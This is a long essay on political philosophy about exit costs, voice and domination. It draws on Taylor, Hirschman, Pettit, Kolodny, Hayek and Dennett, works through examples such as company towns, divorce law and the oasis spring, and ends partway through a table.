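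Whether a price for leaving is fair is still a separate question from how much control it gives, so a fair price may not leave people free to go. An army that pays for a doctor's training may fairly ask her to serve for some years or repay the money, and during those years it has a lot of control over her. A thief who stands in a doorway and asks a penny to step aside has no right to it, but he has almost no control over anyone who wants to pass.

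### The case for cheap exits

If a setter has power over people because leaving is hard, an obvious remedy is to make leaving easier. Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) bases a political programme on this idea. Most republicans have tried to limit power by giving people a say or by binding the powerful with rules. Taylor would rather make it easy to leave, in marriage, at work and in politics, and then rely mostly on competition to limit power.

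Taylor's model is Adam Smith's tradesman, who has a hundred or a thousand customers and so doesn't depend absolutely on any one of them. The opposite case is Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company was almost the only employer for decades. Economists call a sole buyer of labour a *monopsonist*. Suppose such a firm pays ten workers $100 each and would have to pay $105 to attract an eleventh. If everyone gets the same wage, the eleventh worker costs the firm $155, his own wage plus a $5 rise for each of the other ten. If he would bring in $140, the firm doesn't hire him, even though that is more than his wage. So the firm employs fewer people than competing firms would, and it pays them less than the last worker hired brings in. Taylor adds that its workers have no other employer to turn to, which exposes them to managers' whims. His examples from early industry are sexual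 exploitation, beatings and the denial of lunch breaks.

When there are many employers and workers can move freely between them, an employer who underpays or bullies his workers loses them. If workers could leave without losing anything, they wouldn't depend on any particular employer, and Taylor cites both Pettit and Lovett as accepting that domination would then disappear. Managers would still give orders, which Taylor compares to ordering the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The diner lets the chef decide, within limits they both understand, and can eat elsewhere next time. A call-centre worker who reads from her manager's script would be in the diner's position if she had plenty of other job offers, but most call-centre workers probably don't.

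The possibility of leaving restrains an abuser only if leaving is legal and affordable and, Taylor adds, the abuser loses something when it happens. A landlord with a waiting list for every flat won't behave better because one tenant might go. That tenant can still protect himself by leaving, but this doesn't help whoever moves in next.

Partial reform can also backfire. Suppose the better-off residents have an exit cost of 20 and the poorer ones 60, and the state lowers everyone's exit cost by 20. The better-off now lose nothing by leaving, and many leave. The poorer residents still have an exit cost of 40, and they have lost the neighbours who used to write the petitions. Hirschman worried about this with schools, where the parents most willing to fight for improvement were also the first to move their children to private schools. Taylor accepts the worry and concludes that the state should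 lower exit costs further, through measures such as moving vouchers, grants for starting a business and a basic income. He argues that as exit costs fall from a very high level, the most vulnerable first become less secure, then more secure once they too can leave or credibly threaten to. He supports this pattern with examples such as schools and marriages but doesn't estimate the exit cost at which security starts to improve, so a government that had partly lowered exit costs could not tell from his account whether it was still making things worse.

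He prefers these measures to inspecting workplaces and homes because inspectors would need wide discretion, which would make them new masters over the people they inspect. He makes exceptions for children and victims of severe abuse, who may be unable to use a right to leave.

Some critics think easy exit would not prevent domination even if it worked perfectly. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers who can readily leave any firm, and even workers who could leave employment altogether because they have a basic income. If that is right, being able to leave easily shows at most that no single employer has much power over a worker.

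### When leaving gets cheaper

If the republican view is right that what matters is how much people lose by leaving, then reducing that loss should change how setters treat people, including those who stay. The plain exit test doesn't imply this.

The best-known evidence comes from divorce law. From the late 1960s, most American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, but they changed their laws in different years. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used these differences in timing to compare states that had changed their law with states that had not. They found that after the change, suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 per cent, domestic violence by about 30 per cent, and killings of women by their partners by about 10 per cent. They found no clear change in suicide among men.

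These large effects are hard to explain by women leaving in great numbers. According to Taylor, researchers increasingly agree that the new laws contributed only slightly to the rise in divorce, and that this effect faded. Some husbands probably behaved better because their wives could now leave. But the violence figures come from household surveys in two years, 1976 and 1985, so they provide little evidence about whether the decline began when the laws changed.

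Andrew Goodman-Bacon re-examined the suicide result as the main example in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021), a paper about the statistical method. When states reform at different times, the standard calculation sometimes compares a state that reformed late with one that reformed early. If suicides in the early state are still falling because of its own reform, the late state's reform looks less effective than it was. His overall estimate was about 3 fewer suicides per million women. Roughly a quarter of the weight came from these faulty comparisons, which on their own gave a rise of about 3.5 per million. Without them, the estimated fall is a little over 5 per million. However, the estimate shrinks a great deal under other reasonable choices, such as giving populous states more weight. The evidence still leans towards easier divorce having saved some women's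 lives, but less firmly than the original figures suggest.

The second study comes closer to Taylor's example of the monopsonist. Until 2011, a migrant worker in the United Arab Emirates whose contract had ended generally needed his employer's written permission to take another job there. Without it, he had to leave the country and wait six months before returning to a new job. A reform in January 2011 let workers change employers without permission once their contracts expired. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), linked payroll records to government records of contracts. They compared workers whose contracts expired after the reform with those whose contracts expired before it.

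Earnings rose by about 10 per cent. More workers changed employer, but more also stayed with their firm, because far fewer went home. That makes sense if the old rules had left a dissatisfied worker with little choice but to stay with his employer or fly home to Kerala. The reform gave him better alternatives, so employers had to pay more to keep him. The study measures wages and job changes, so it can't show whether managers also became more polite or lost the power to keep workers quiet. It is good evidence that employers had gained financially from making it hard for workers to leave.

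In both of these cases a law had made leaving costly. No such law applies to social media, and anyone can delete an app in under a minute. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments on American college students with real money at stake. To deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual, students needed to be paid an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the deactivation would also cover the other students at their university, users were on average willing to pay for it, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

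So a student who leaves TikTok by herself loses something worth $59 to her, but the typical student would be better off if they all left together. She stays largely because the others do. The app makes leaving hard in a different way from anything in the table, because it makes life outside it worse. The owner of a town could do something similar if everyone's friends lived there. The company did not lock the students in, and they mostly keep one another on the app, but it can show them many more advertisements before any of them leaves. The figures cover students over four weeks, and people who left for a year might well find other ways to see their friends.

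This case is hard for the plain exit test, which implies that the company has no control over users who would be glad to see its product vanish. The case is also awkward for Taylor, since a voucher that helps one student leave does little good unless her friends get one too.

### Cheaper for whom

The reform in the Emirates hurt new migrants, because firms that could no longer count on keeping migrants cheaply recruited fewer new ones and paid them less. *‘I’m Outta Here’* (2021) argues more broadly that power is relational, so making it easier for one side to leave can make the other side more dependent.

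The paper's first case is divorce in a country where women can hardly find paid work and the state gives nothing to those who divorce. A reform makes divorce easy and ends the duty to support a former spouse. Leaving then costs a husband less, and his wife depends more on his goodwill. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the marriage is worth 100 to each of them. Divorce without maintenance would leave him at 70 and her at 40, and maintenance would move 25 from him to her. Ending maintenance therefore cuts his loss from divorce from 55 to 30 and raises hers from 35 to 60.

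| | Husband's exit cost | Wife's exit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce with maintenance | 55 | 35 |
| Divorce without maintenance | 30 | 60 |

The law stops neither of them from leaving, so in that sense both are as free to leave as they were before. But he can now threaten to go, and she has good reason to give in. Taylor reports some evidence that the actual reforms put stay-at-home mothers at a disadvantage. This need not contradict the drop in suicides, since a change can help women on average and still hurt those with the least to fall back on.

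The other case is capital flight. A rich taxpayer or a large company that can move abroad cheaply has little to fear from a government. But the government may fear losing jobs and tax revenue, and legislators may write tax laws that suit those who could leave, which then also bind those who can't. *‘I’m Outta Here’* follows Pettit in suggesting that the state could make leaving more expensive without forbidding it, for instance by taxing its citizens wherever they live, as the United States does.

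It is less clear whether this is domination in Pettit's sense. A single company is an agent and can make threats, but Miikka Jaarte points out in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* that investors as a class are usually not an agent. Thousands of them may sell a country's bonds in the same week without anyone having decided that they should. Dowding's difficulty about groups applies here too, and Pettit's response to it would imply that the investors do not dominate. Jaarte thinks they do, and offers a new theory of domination by unorganised groups to explain how. Whether the investors coordinated may make little difference to a finance minister who has just dropped a tax for fear of them.

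Swedish inheritance law applies the same reasoning to families. Children have a right to half of the estate whatever the will says, even as adults and even if they have quarrelled with their parents. A daughter who changes her religion therefore has less to lose by breaking with her parents, because they cannot disinherit her entirely. Rules that let employers dismiss certain workers only for good cause offer similar protection.

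The same approach would have helped in Pullman. Cheaper moving would have helped the tenants somewhat, but they feared eviction, so they needed it to be harder for the company to end the relationship. Requiring the company to give a year's notice, or to give its reasons in court, would have weakened its hold over tenants who didn't want to move.

*‘I’m Outta Here’* argues that leaving should usually be easy, but generally harder for the stronger party than for the weaker one. It should be easy where someone's freedom depends on being able to change her situation, as with a wife who wants a divorce, even if her husband gets less of a say. It should be harder where someone's freedom depends on keeping things as they are, as with people who have nothing else to live on, and the parties should then settle more between them. These rules are sensible, but applying them requires someone to judge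 who is the stronger party and which interests count as freedom. An unhappy husband with no savings and a wife who depends on his wages may each claim protection, and the rules give a court no simple way to choose between them.

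## The view that a say can do the work of exit

A court that made the Pullman company give reasons for each eviction would have protected the tenants' homes, but the company would still have set the rents and decided where the shops went. The tenants would have needed a say in those decisions to affect them. Some philosophers think that people who share control over the conditions they live under are not controlled by anyone else, even if they can never leave.

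Whether having a say can substitute for being able to leave depends partly on how speaking up and leaving affect each other. Hirschman worked out this relationship in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*.

### Why the critics leave first

Hirschman begins with an organisation that has got worse for a reason its managers could fix, such as a school whose teaching has slipped. Milton Friedman wanted parents to express their views by moving their children to another school, instead of going through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman remarked that someone less well trained in economics might think the direct way to express a view is to express it.

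He agreed that departures can get a firm to improve. Some customers have to notice the decline and leave, which warns the managers, while others have to stay and keep paying until the managers have fixed the problem. But his worry about schools was that a fall in quality may drive out the wrong people, because the first to go may be those who care about quality most. When a firm raises its price, by contrast, it first loses the customers who hardly thought its product worth the old price.

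Suppose a free state school has a quality of 10, and a private school nearby has a quality of 12 and charges a fee of 8. A parent who values each point of quality at *v* will move her child if

$$v \times (q_{\text{private}} - q_{\text{state}}) > \text{fee}$$

One mother values each point at 3. Moving would gain her 6, which is less than the fee, so she stays. Then the state school slips to 8. Moving would now gain her 12, which is more than the fee, so she leaves. Her neighbour, who values each point at 1, would gain only 4 and stays. The school has lost the parent who minded most and could probably have told the head teacher what was wrong. If there had been no private school, she would have had good reason to complain. Hirschman concludes that in such cases a monopoly with no rivals may be better than a monopoly with a few expensive rivals.

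### Setters who are glad to see people go

Departures also put little pressure on managers who don't need the customers. Hirschman developed his theory from the case of Nigeria's state railways, which performed badly for years despite competition from lorries for long-distance freight. The treasury covered the losses, and the customers with most reason to demand reform had already switched to lorries. He calls this kind of organisation a *lazy monopoly*. Its managers prefer a quiet life to growth, and a little competition helps them by drawing away the customers who would complain.

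Governments can benefit in the same way. Hirschman notes that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. The region's republics granted asylum so generously that he thought the practice could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

This weakens the main argument for the exit test's first claim, that whoever can leave is not controlled. The argument is that a setter who pushes too hard loses her people. But she may want to lose some of them. If the town's owner only wants to be rid of criticism, she won't care whether her critics keep quiet or move out.

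The lazy monopoly is still not a clear counterexample to the first claim. A railway that loses freight through carelessness neglects its customers but doesn't control them. The people who remain may also be those who would lose most by leaving, and a republican would say they were never really free to go. Hirschman does show that open exits can leave a setter unchecked, but she may or may not use that freedom to make the remaining people do what she wants.

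Loyalty can slow the departures. Hirschman uses *loyalty* to mean an attachment that keeps someone in an organisation she could leave. A loyal member may stay and press for change as long as she thinks it will come. Hirschman thinks loyalty is most useful when a slightly better alternative is readily available, because critics would otherwise leave at once. But managers can ignore a member if everyone knows she will never leave.

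In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa (2022) recalls that Brian Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could use to explain almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak. Someone can therefore stay and say nothing, like a resident who keeps quiet about an eviction because he likes his house.

### Whether protest needs a way out

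If complaints carry weight only because the person complaining might leave, a say can't replace exit. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, reach roughly this conclusion with a formal model. In the model, a government takes something from a citizen, perhaps through a tax, and she can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives back what it took only if it needs her to stay and she would do better by leaving than by accepting the loss. Under those conditions she may not have to say anything. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have taken its money abroad.

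Schoppa objects that the model of Clark and colleagues leaves out how people come to act together. He borrows an example from Luis Medina in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, so once some people protest, others have a strong reason to join them. The dictator doesn't know how much people will bear, so he may raise the price in steps and pull back at the first protests, long before anyone could overthrow him. The model can't represent this, because it assumes that the government already knows everything relevant and that one side can gain only what the other loses.

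Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond well when leaving is very easy, badly when it is moderately hard, and well again when it is impossible. Taylor also thinks that making it a little easier to leave can do harm, but he would keep going until leaving is easy. Schoppa doubts that this is possible for schools and hospitals, since most people can use only those nearby. He derives his prediction from theory, and he calls for experiments on how people actually choose. Mark Warren, one of the theorists he criticises, reasonably worries that people with little time, education or organisation may fall silent when they have no way out.

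### East Germany in 1989

Hirschman had treated exit and voice mainly as rivals, reasoning that less protest builds up when discontented people can leave. For a long time East Germany seemed to support this view. Millions of people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and afterwards it let some of its critics leave and expelled others.

In East Germany in 1989, leaving and protesting grew together. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) describes how large-scale flight to West Germany combined with ever larger demonstrations to bring down the regime. Hirschman credits Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, with pointing out that these events contradicted the idea that leaving and protesting work against each other. Some of the demonstrators in Leipzig chanted that they wanted out, while others chanted that they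 were staying. In September a Berlin newspaper reported that the two groups had marched separately. The government had found it convenient to get rid of critics, and activists later told Hirschman that "we're staying here" could also mean "you won't get rid of us".

When thousands of people leave at once, everyone can see how widespread the discontent is, which one person's quiet departure doesn't show. The flight from East Germany drove people who wanted to stay onto the streets to demand that the country change. But East Germans could leave for a larger, richer German state that accepted them as citizens, an option few discontented people have. The case therefore shows that exit can set off voice, but not that it usually will.

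*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) develops a theory of how exit and voice affect collective action. Emigration reveals discontent, but it also takes away the friends and colleagues a protest needs. In an earlier statistical study of East German counties, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found that protest rose with emigration up to a point, then fell as emigration increased further. The rise is weaker evidence that emigration affects protest, because an unhappy county would probably have more emigration and more protest even if neither caused the other. Discontent does not so easily explain the fall.

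### Sharing control over the conditions

A petition to the owner of the town counts as *voice* in Hirschman's sense whether she throws it away unread or reads it carefully and then does as she likes. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines an autocracy with lively public debate about every decision, where the autocrat always has the last word and follows his own judgement. His subjects have plenty of voice but no control, so voice alone can't replace exit.

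Philip Pettit gives an example of what more they would need. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. That evening he asks for it, and she refuses. She is interfering with him, but on terms that he set and can change, so Pettit thinks she does not dominate him.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit applies the same idea to the state. As Taylor (2016) summarises the argument, a state does not dominate its people as long as they share equally in controlling its direction. This requires a well-designed constitutional democracy and citizens who are ready to speak out against arbitrary uses of power. For Pettit, citizens must therefore be able to challenge particular decisions as well as vote, for instance in the courts or by protest.

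Suppose the residents of the owner's town can't find a home anywhere else, but their leases give them an elected assembly that can dismiss the manager, overturn her rules and tell her what to do. If she tries to evict a man for criticising her, the assembly can stop her. The rules still affect what he does; for example, he may have to turn his music down at eleven. But the manager can no longer threaten him with eviction to stop him criticising her unless the assembly lets her.

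On this view, the exit test's second claim, that whoever cannot leave is controlled, is false. A citizen whom no other country will admit might still be free from control, as long as she and her fellow citizens control the government. The view is less definite about the first claim, since Pettit thinks that people who would lose something by leaving also need some control over the setter. The ability to leave and a share in control are then two ways of limiting the setter's power, and people who have little of one need more of the other.

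### When a hierarchy is acceptable

Niko Kolodny treats the ability to leave as one consideration among several. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to stand below others in a social hierarchy, which consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard. Many such inequalities are harmless because of what he calls *tempering factors*. He lists four that reduce the inequality itself: the encounter may be a one-off, the inequality may apply only in certain places or roles, there may be narrow limits on what the person in charge can do or command, or the inequality may be *escapable*, meaning that people can get away from it "at will, with little cost or difficulty".

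Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, describes escapability simply as the possibility of exit from the power relationship. On that description, a tenant who would lose his friends and his job by moving could still escape his landlord. He couldn't on Kolodny's description, which takes into account what a person would lose by leaving.

The table applies the four factors to one of Kolodny's own examples, a flight attendant, and to two other setters.

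| | Flight attendant | Owner of the town | National government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How long it lasts** | One flight | As long as the lease | Often a lifetime |
| **Where it applies** | The cabin | Homes, shops and streets | The whole country |
| **What it covers** | Safety and order on board | Rents, trade, noise and meetings | Almost anything a law can cover |
| **How people escape** | They can't until the plane lands | By moving house | By emigrating, if another country admits them |

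Airline passengers can't get off in mid-air, yet few of them would object to a flight attendant's authority. Kolodny thinks they would have a complaint if she used it corruptly. He sets two conditions on such power. Under *Impersonal Justification*, her power must serve the public interest, or other reasons that don't depend on her own interests or relationships, at least as well as any alternative would. Under *Least Discretion*, she may use only as much discretion as those reasons require. In another of his examples, a boss tells an employee to wash the boss's car or be fired. The boss seems to fail both conditions, and the employee's freedom to resign would hardly answer the complaint.

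For more serious inequalities, Kolodny adds *Equal Influence*, which means that everyone subject to a power has as much opportunity as anyone else to influence its use. In his symposium reply, he says that if an inequality still reaches a first threshold after the four factors are taken into account, it has to meet the first two conditions. If it reaches a higher threshold, it has to meet Equal Influence too. Kolodny suggests that flight attendants and professors reach only the first threshold, while at least the higher parts of the state reach both. This is his answer to Giulia Bistagnino, who had asked why a benevolent government without elections would not be good enough.

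Kolodny's scheme seems to let exit and a say partly substitute for each other, since escapability helps determine which threshold a power reaches. A landlord whose tenants could move next door tomorrow may not need to give them a vote, but she might if she owned the only houses for a thousand miles. However, Kolodny's reply gives no way to measure the thresholds, so people could agree on every fact about the town and still disagree about whether its owner's power has reached the second one.

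Kolodny's theory also addresses a slightly different question from the exit test, because he asks when a hierarchy is objectionable. The flight attendant has a good deal of control over when passengers stand up, and Kolodny sees nothing wrong with it. So he gives a good reason to think that power people can't escape may be acceptable, but he doesn't show that it isn't control.

### One vote among a million

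A single voter in a large country has almost no power to change anything. Suppose a million other people vote by tossing fair coins. The chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 1{,}000{,}000}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}250}$$

If the coins are slightly biased, so that each voter has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the same side, the chance of a tie falls to about one in 10⁹⁰. Nobody knows the exact bias before a real election, so the odds usually lie between these figures, but any one voter still has a poor chance of deciding the result. Someone who can leave, by contrast, can change his own circumstances whatever everyone else does.

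Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, illustrates the objection with a bondsman who chooses his next master together with a million others in his position. The choice does little to lessen his servitude. Sharp calls the objection powerful but thinks it oversimplifies Kolodny's position, since Kolodny never relies on equal votes alone. Kolodny also requires regular elections, and representatives who see themselves as bound to carry out the people's will and who meet the conditions about reasons and discretion. An elected master who can do as he likes fails most of these requirements.

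Kolodny's argument also requires the people as a whole to control their officials, so that nobody is subordinate to those officials. Wilson (2024), in his review of *The Pecking Order*, lists three powers this control requires: choosing who holds office, restraining or overruling what officials decide, and giving them instructions that they follow. Kolodny thinks voters can give instructions by choosing between clear party platforms. Wilson wonders whether voters would then be equals on election day and subordinates until the next one, much as Rousseau said of the English. Sharp doubts that voters in a realistic democracy are clearly in charge, since politicians shape what voters want as well as responding to it.

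Kolodny allows representatives to act on what they expect voters to want at the next election, and to try to change voters' minds by argument. But he thinks it isn't democratic for them to press on with a policy when they have plainly failed to persuade people. This is a sensible standard for politicians, but it doesn't make any one vote more powerful.

Perhaps a voter's influence doesn't have to be large. Kolodny's concern is that nobody should stand below anybody else, and a voter who has as much influence as everyone else meets that standard even if the influence is tiny. This answers a complaint about inferiority well, but it is a poor answer to a complaint about control. If a million equals vote to forbid someone to criticise evictions, he has to keep quiet even though no single person is his superior. Pettit's version answers the complaint about control better because it includes the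 power to challenge decisions, and one person with a good case can sometimes get a court to strike down a law that millions voted for.

### Minorities that always lose

The problem is worse when the same people lose every time. Suppose 60 residents of a town belong to one church and 40 to another, and they vote along those lines on every question. Each resident has one vote, but the 40 would get the same results without theirs. If they can't move away either, they have neither exit nor an effective voice.

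Northern Ireland came close to this. Unionists won every election to its parliament from 1921 until the British government suspended it in 1972, and the Catholic minority, about a third of the population, never had a realistic chance of governing. Catholics could leave, and they emigrated at a higher rate than Protestants. But each one who left reduced the minority's vote, as Hirschman's theory would suggest.

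Pettit replies that a vote is not enough if it can never affect the result. Under what he calls the *tough luck* test, someone should be able to regard a decision that goes against her as bad luck, with no reason to suspect a hostile will behind it. A motorist who loses a vote over the route of a new road can usually see it that way, but the 40 can't if the town puts every rubbish dump next to their church.

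Kolodny could reply that the majority's power fails the condition of Impersonal Justification, since serving the public interest means improving each person's situation and making fair trade-offs between people. He can also object to the contempt behind such decisions. He gives the example of a law that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, although both punishments deter equally well. The law gives neither group more power, but it shows less regard for black people, and he thinks they have a complaint.

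These replies give the 40 good grounds for objecting, but few of the protections involved come from having a vote. A court that stops the town from dumping rubbish beside their church protects them by limiting what the majority may do, and it would protect them just as well if they had no votes.

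## The view that the character of the conditions decides

On the fourth view, whether a setter controls people depends on what sort of conditions she imposes and what she can do with those conditions. Limits on what she can do matter more than whether people have a vote or can leave, so people might be free of her control even in a place they can never leave.

The simplest argument for this view is that nobody can escape gravity, yet gravity doesn't control anyone. It only limits how high people can jump, what they can lift and what they can build. So an environment with no way out may still only frame what people do, and the exit test's second claim, that whoever cannot leave is controlled, looks false.

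The argument doesn't yet refute the second claim, which is about whoever sets the conditions, because no person set the laws of physics. A counterexample would need conditions that somebody did set, that people can't escape, and that still don't give the setter control. Bartle's online games suggest that resembling physics isn't enough, since the developers who write a game's physics can rewrite it if they dislike what the players are doing. Defenders of the view therefore have to identify what makes physics harmless and show that conditions set by people can have the same feature.

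### The owner of the spring

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek treats freedom purely as a relation between people. A climber who has fallen into a crevasse and can't get out is in a terrible position, but Hayek would call him unfree only figuratively, because no one is holding him there. For Hayek, a person's freedom depends on whether somebody else has the power to manipulate her conditions so that she acts on his will instead of her own, not on how many options she has.

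Hayek calls the use of such a power *coercion*. One person controls another's circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, she has to serve his ends instead of following a coherent plan of her own. She still makes a choice, as a blackmailer's victim does when she decides to pay, but the blackmailer has arranged the alternatives so that paying is the least painful. For Hayek, coercion requires both a threat of harm and the intention to use it to bring about particular conduct. A neighbour whose dreadful noise drives her out of the house does not coerce her, because he isn't trying to get her to do anything.

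On this account, the terms people set for one another are rarely coercive. A hostess may insist on a certain style of dress, and a famous painter may ask an enormous fee. But Hayek sees a clear case of coercion in an oasis where one person owns the only remaining spring. People settled there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because a second spring dried up, they had to do whatever the owner demanded to survive.

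In this example, the owner can coerce people mainly because they cannot go elsewhere for water. When there were two springs, an owner who demanded obedience would have lost her customers to the other one. Hayek says that a monopolist can coerce people only if she can withhold something indispensable, and that competition deprives owners of coercive power. He makes a similar point about mining towns, where a manager might exercise "an entirely arbitrary and capricious tyranny" over a man he disliked, though he expects such cases to be rare in a prosperous, competitive society. His view of the oasis is therefore close to that of the republicans who measure power by what people would lose by leaving.

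He would make the owner charge everyone the same price and forbid her to discriminate, rather than dig another spring or pay for the settlers to move. The settlers would be as stuck as before, and she could still overcharge all of them, but she could no longer raise the price for a man who had criticised her without raising it for everybody.

### Laws as natural obstacles

Hayek also relies on equal treatment when he turns from monopolists to the state, and here the ability to leave plays little part. He argues that a rule is no different from a natural obstacle if people know it in advance, it applies equally to everyone in similar circumstances, and they can avoid the penalty by what they do. A man knows that his house will burn down if he builds a bonfire on his living-room floor, and that he will go to jail if he sets fire to his neighbour's house. He can use both facts in making his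 plans and still decide for himself how to spend his time.

Hayek contrasts laws with commands. A pure command settles what someone will do, and the action serves the ends of whoever gave the command. A pure law only gives people one more thing to take into account. Most real rules fall somewhere in between, and the more specific a law is, the more it resembles a command. A tribal chief might prescribe every movement his people make, tell them what results he wants and leave the details to them, or let them pursue their own ends within limits he has fixed.

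For Hayek, general laws leave people free largely because lawmakers don't know who will come under them, in what circumstances, or what those people will be trying to do at the time. A lawmaker therefore can't be using such a law to get a particular person to do a particular thing. Hayek writes that a person's action can hardly be subject to the will of someone who doesn't know that person exists. This ignorance is supposed to protect citizens, whereas the settlers at the oasis would have been protected by a second spring.

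Taxes and military service are harder cases for Hayek, because people can't avoid them by behaving differently. He thinks they lose much of their evil if they are predictable and are imposed regardless of what each person would otherwise have done. A young man who knows he will have to serve for a fixed period can plan a career around it, though Hayek admits that conscription involves severe coercion while it lasts. Jury service comes without warning, so states choose jurors by lot, which keeps any official from deciding whom to burden.

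A citizen whom no other country will admit is therefore a good case for Hayek. The people who wrote the laws she lives under had never heard of her and weren't trying to get her to do anything in particular. If that means they don't control her, the second claim is false.

### Hamowy's objections

Ronald Hamowy (1961) attacks both halves of this account in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*. He asks what a reasonable price for the water would be. It can't be the competitive price, because nobody can tell what that is without competition. The owner might charge one dollar a gallon, or ten, or a thousand, and Hayek gives no way to tell at what point an ordinary contract becomes coercion. She might ask only for the settlers' friendship. Or she might believe that the spring is sacred to her gods and refuse to sell at any price. Although the settlers would then die of thirst, she would not be coercing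 them by Hayek's definition, because she would not be making them do anything.

Hayek also said that terms can be coercive when a service is crucial to preserving what someone most values. Hamowy imagines a guest who cares enormously about his social standing and whose host will admit him only in formal dress, but his dinner jacket is at the cleaner's. The host may also demand that he wash the china and silver after the party. Hayek's wording seems to imply that the host is coercing him, which is ridiculous.

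The more serious objection is that a law can treat everyone alike and still be terrible. Hamowy's example is a law that enslaves every male citizen for two years at some time between the ages of 18 and 36. He points out that conscription does this, and that Hayek accepts conscription in a free society. He later argued in *Law and the Liberal Society* (1978) that people can be as unfree under Hayek's rule of law as under a government with broad discretion.

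Hayek replied later in 1961, in *Freedom and Coercion*, that a coercer has to leave someone worse off than he would have been without the coercer's action. An expensive offer only adds an option, so the host does not coerce his guest. But the owner of the spring also adds an option, since a settler who refuses her terms is no worse off than if she had never existed. Hayek conceded that the exact distinction might be hard to state. He compared the spring to an urgent operation that only one available doctor can perform. He argued that people have a right to count on help at a normal price in such emergencies, so someone who offers it only on unusual terms harms them.

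This probably matches how most people feel about the oasis, but it makes whether the owner coerces the settlers depend on what she owes them. In his book, Hayek had refused to define coercion in terms of rights, because he regarded rights as part of the means of preventing coercion. People who disagree about rights will also disagree about the case. Murray Rothbard, in a piece carried by Mises Daily, thinks the spring is no different from the painter's fee, since the owner is merely declining an exchange.

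Hayek answered that he had never thought it enough for laws to be general. He also held that the state should coerce people only to prevent worse coercion. But if officials could judge in each case whether that was necessary, everyone would be at the mercy of their judgement, so he wanted general rules as a second safeguard. He defended conscription by arguing that a worse threat might come from abroad, and he credited it with keeping the Swiss free for so long. He conceded that general rules can oppress dissenters, especially over religion.

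The concession shows where the argument from ignorance fails. Suppose a lawmaker who is a devout Baptist requires everyone, herself included, to attend a Baptist church on Sunday mornings. The rule is general and known in advance. She knows nothing about most of the people it covers, yet she knows where they will be on Sunday morning. Her ignorance protects them only in matters that the rule leaves open. So generality doesn't explain why some inescapable rules are harmless, although it often accompanies whatever does.

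### Control as steering

In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. His definition doesn't mention exit, rights or generality. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it because she can make it climb, bank or land as she pleases. She can't make it turn inside out, but she doesn't need to be able to, because that isn't one of its normal states. The wind may affect the plane's path more than she does, but it doesn't control the plane because it has no wants.

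In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) compares ballistic trajectories with remote control to show that causing something differs from controlling it. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't correct its course after letting go. A drone pilot can correct the drone's course, and Dennett points out that everything she does depends on current feedback about the effects of each push on the joystick.

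A test for setters follows from the definition. Let *f*(*c*) be what a person does under conditions *c*, and let *C* be all the conditions that the setter is able to impose. The choices she can get from him are then

$$R = \{\, f(c) : c \in C \,\}$$

If he would go to church whatever she did, *R* contains only one choice about churchgoing, and she has no control over it. She has more control the more of his normal choices *R* includes, provided she knows which conditions will produce which choice. An observer sees only the conditions she set and the choice he made, so the observer has to ask whether she would have set different conditions if she had wanted a different choice from him. If she would have, and he would then have chosen differently, his choice depends on what she wants. If she would have set the same conditions whatever she wanted from him, she isn't using them to control him,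 however few options they leave him.

Gravity passes the test because it has no wishes. Most traffic law also passes, at least with respect to where people drive and why, but the Baptist lawmaker does not. If she had wanted people at mass on Sundays, she would have written a different law, and they would have gone to mass. That seems to be the right result, and Hayek's test of generality does not give it.

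Exit still matters on this account because it removes choices from *R*. If a resident of the owner's town would rather leave than inform on his brother, the owner can't get him to inform. But for any resident who would rather keep quiet about evictions than leave, silence is in *R* even though he is free to go. Being able to leave limits what a setter can get from someone but doesn't eliminate it, so this account's test counts against the exit test's first claim as well as its second.

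The word "would" may make the test too narrow. Suppose the pious owner of the spring wants a house, and the thirsty settlers would gladly build her one in return for water. She still won't sell, so the test finds no control, because she wouldn't change the conditions to get what she wanted. But Dennett's definition is about what A *can* do, and she could get a house built tomorrow if she lost her faith. A republican would rightly say that the settlers are at her mercy in the meantime. It seems better to ask what the setter could do, and to treat her scruples as a reason to expect that she won't use her control. If a lease or a court would stop her even if she changed her mind, she has less control.

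### The owner's town again

This test divides the conditions in the owner's town into those she can adjust to get something from a particular resident and those she can't, rather than giving a single verdict on the whole town.

| Condition | Can she aim it at one resident? | What she can get with it |
|---|---|---|
| Elms along the main street | No | More people walking there |
| No music after eleven | No | Quiet nights from everyone |
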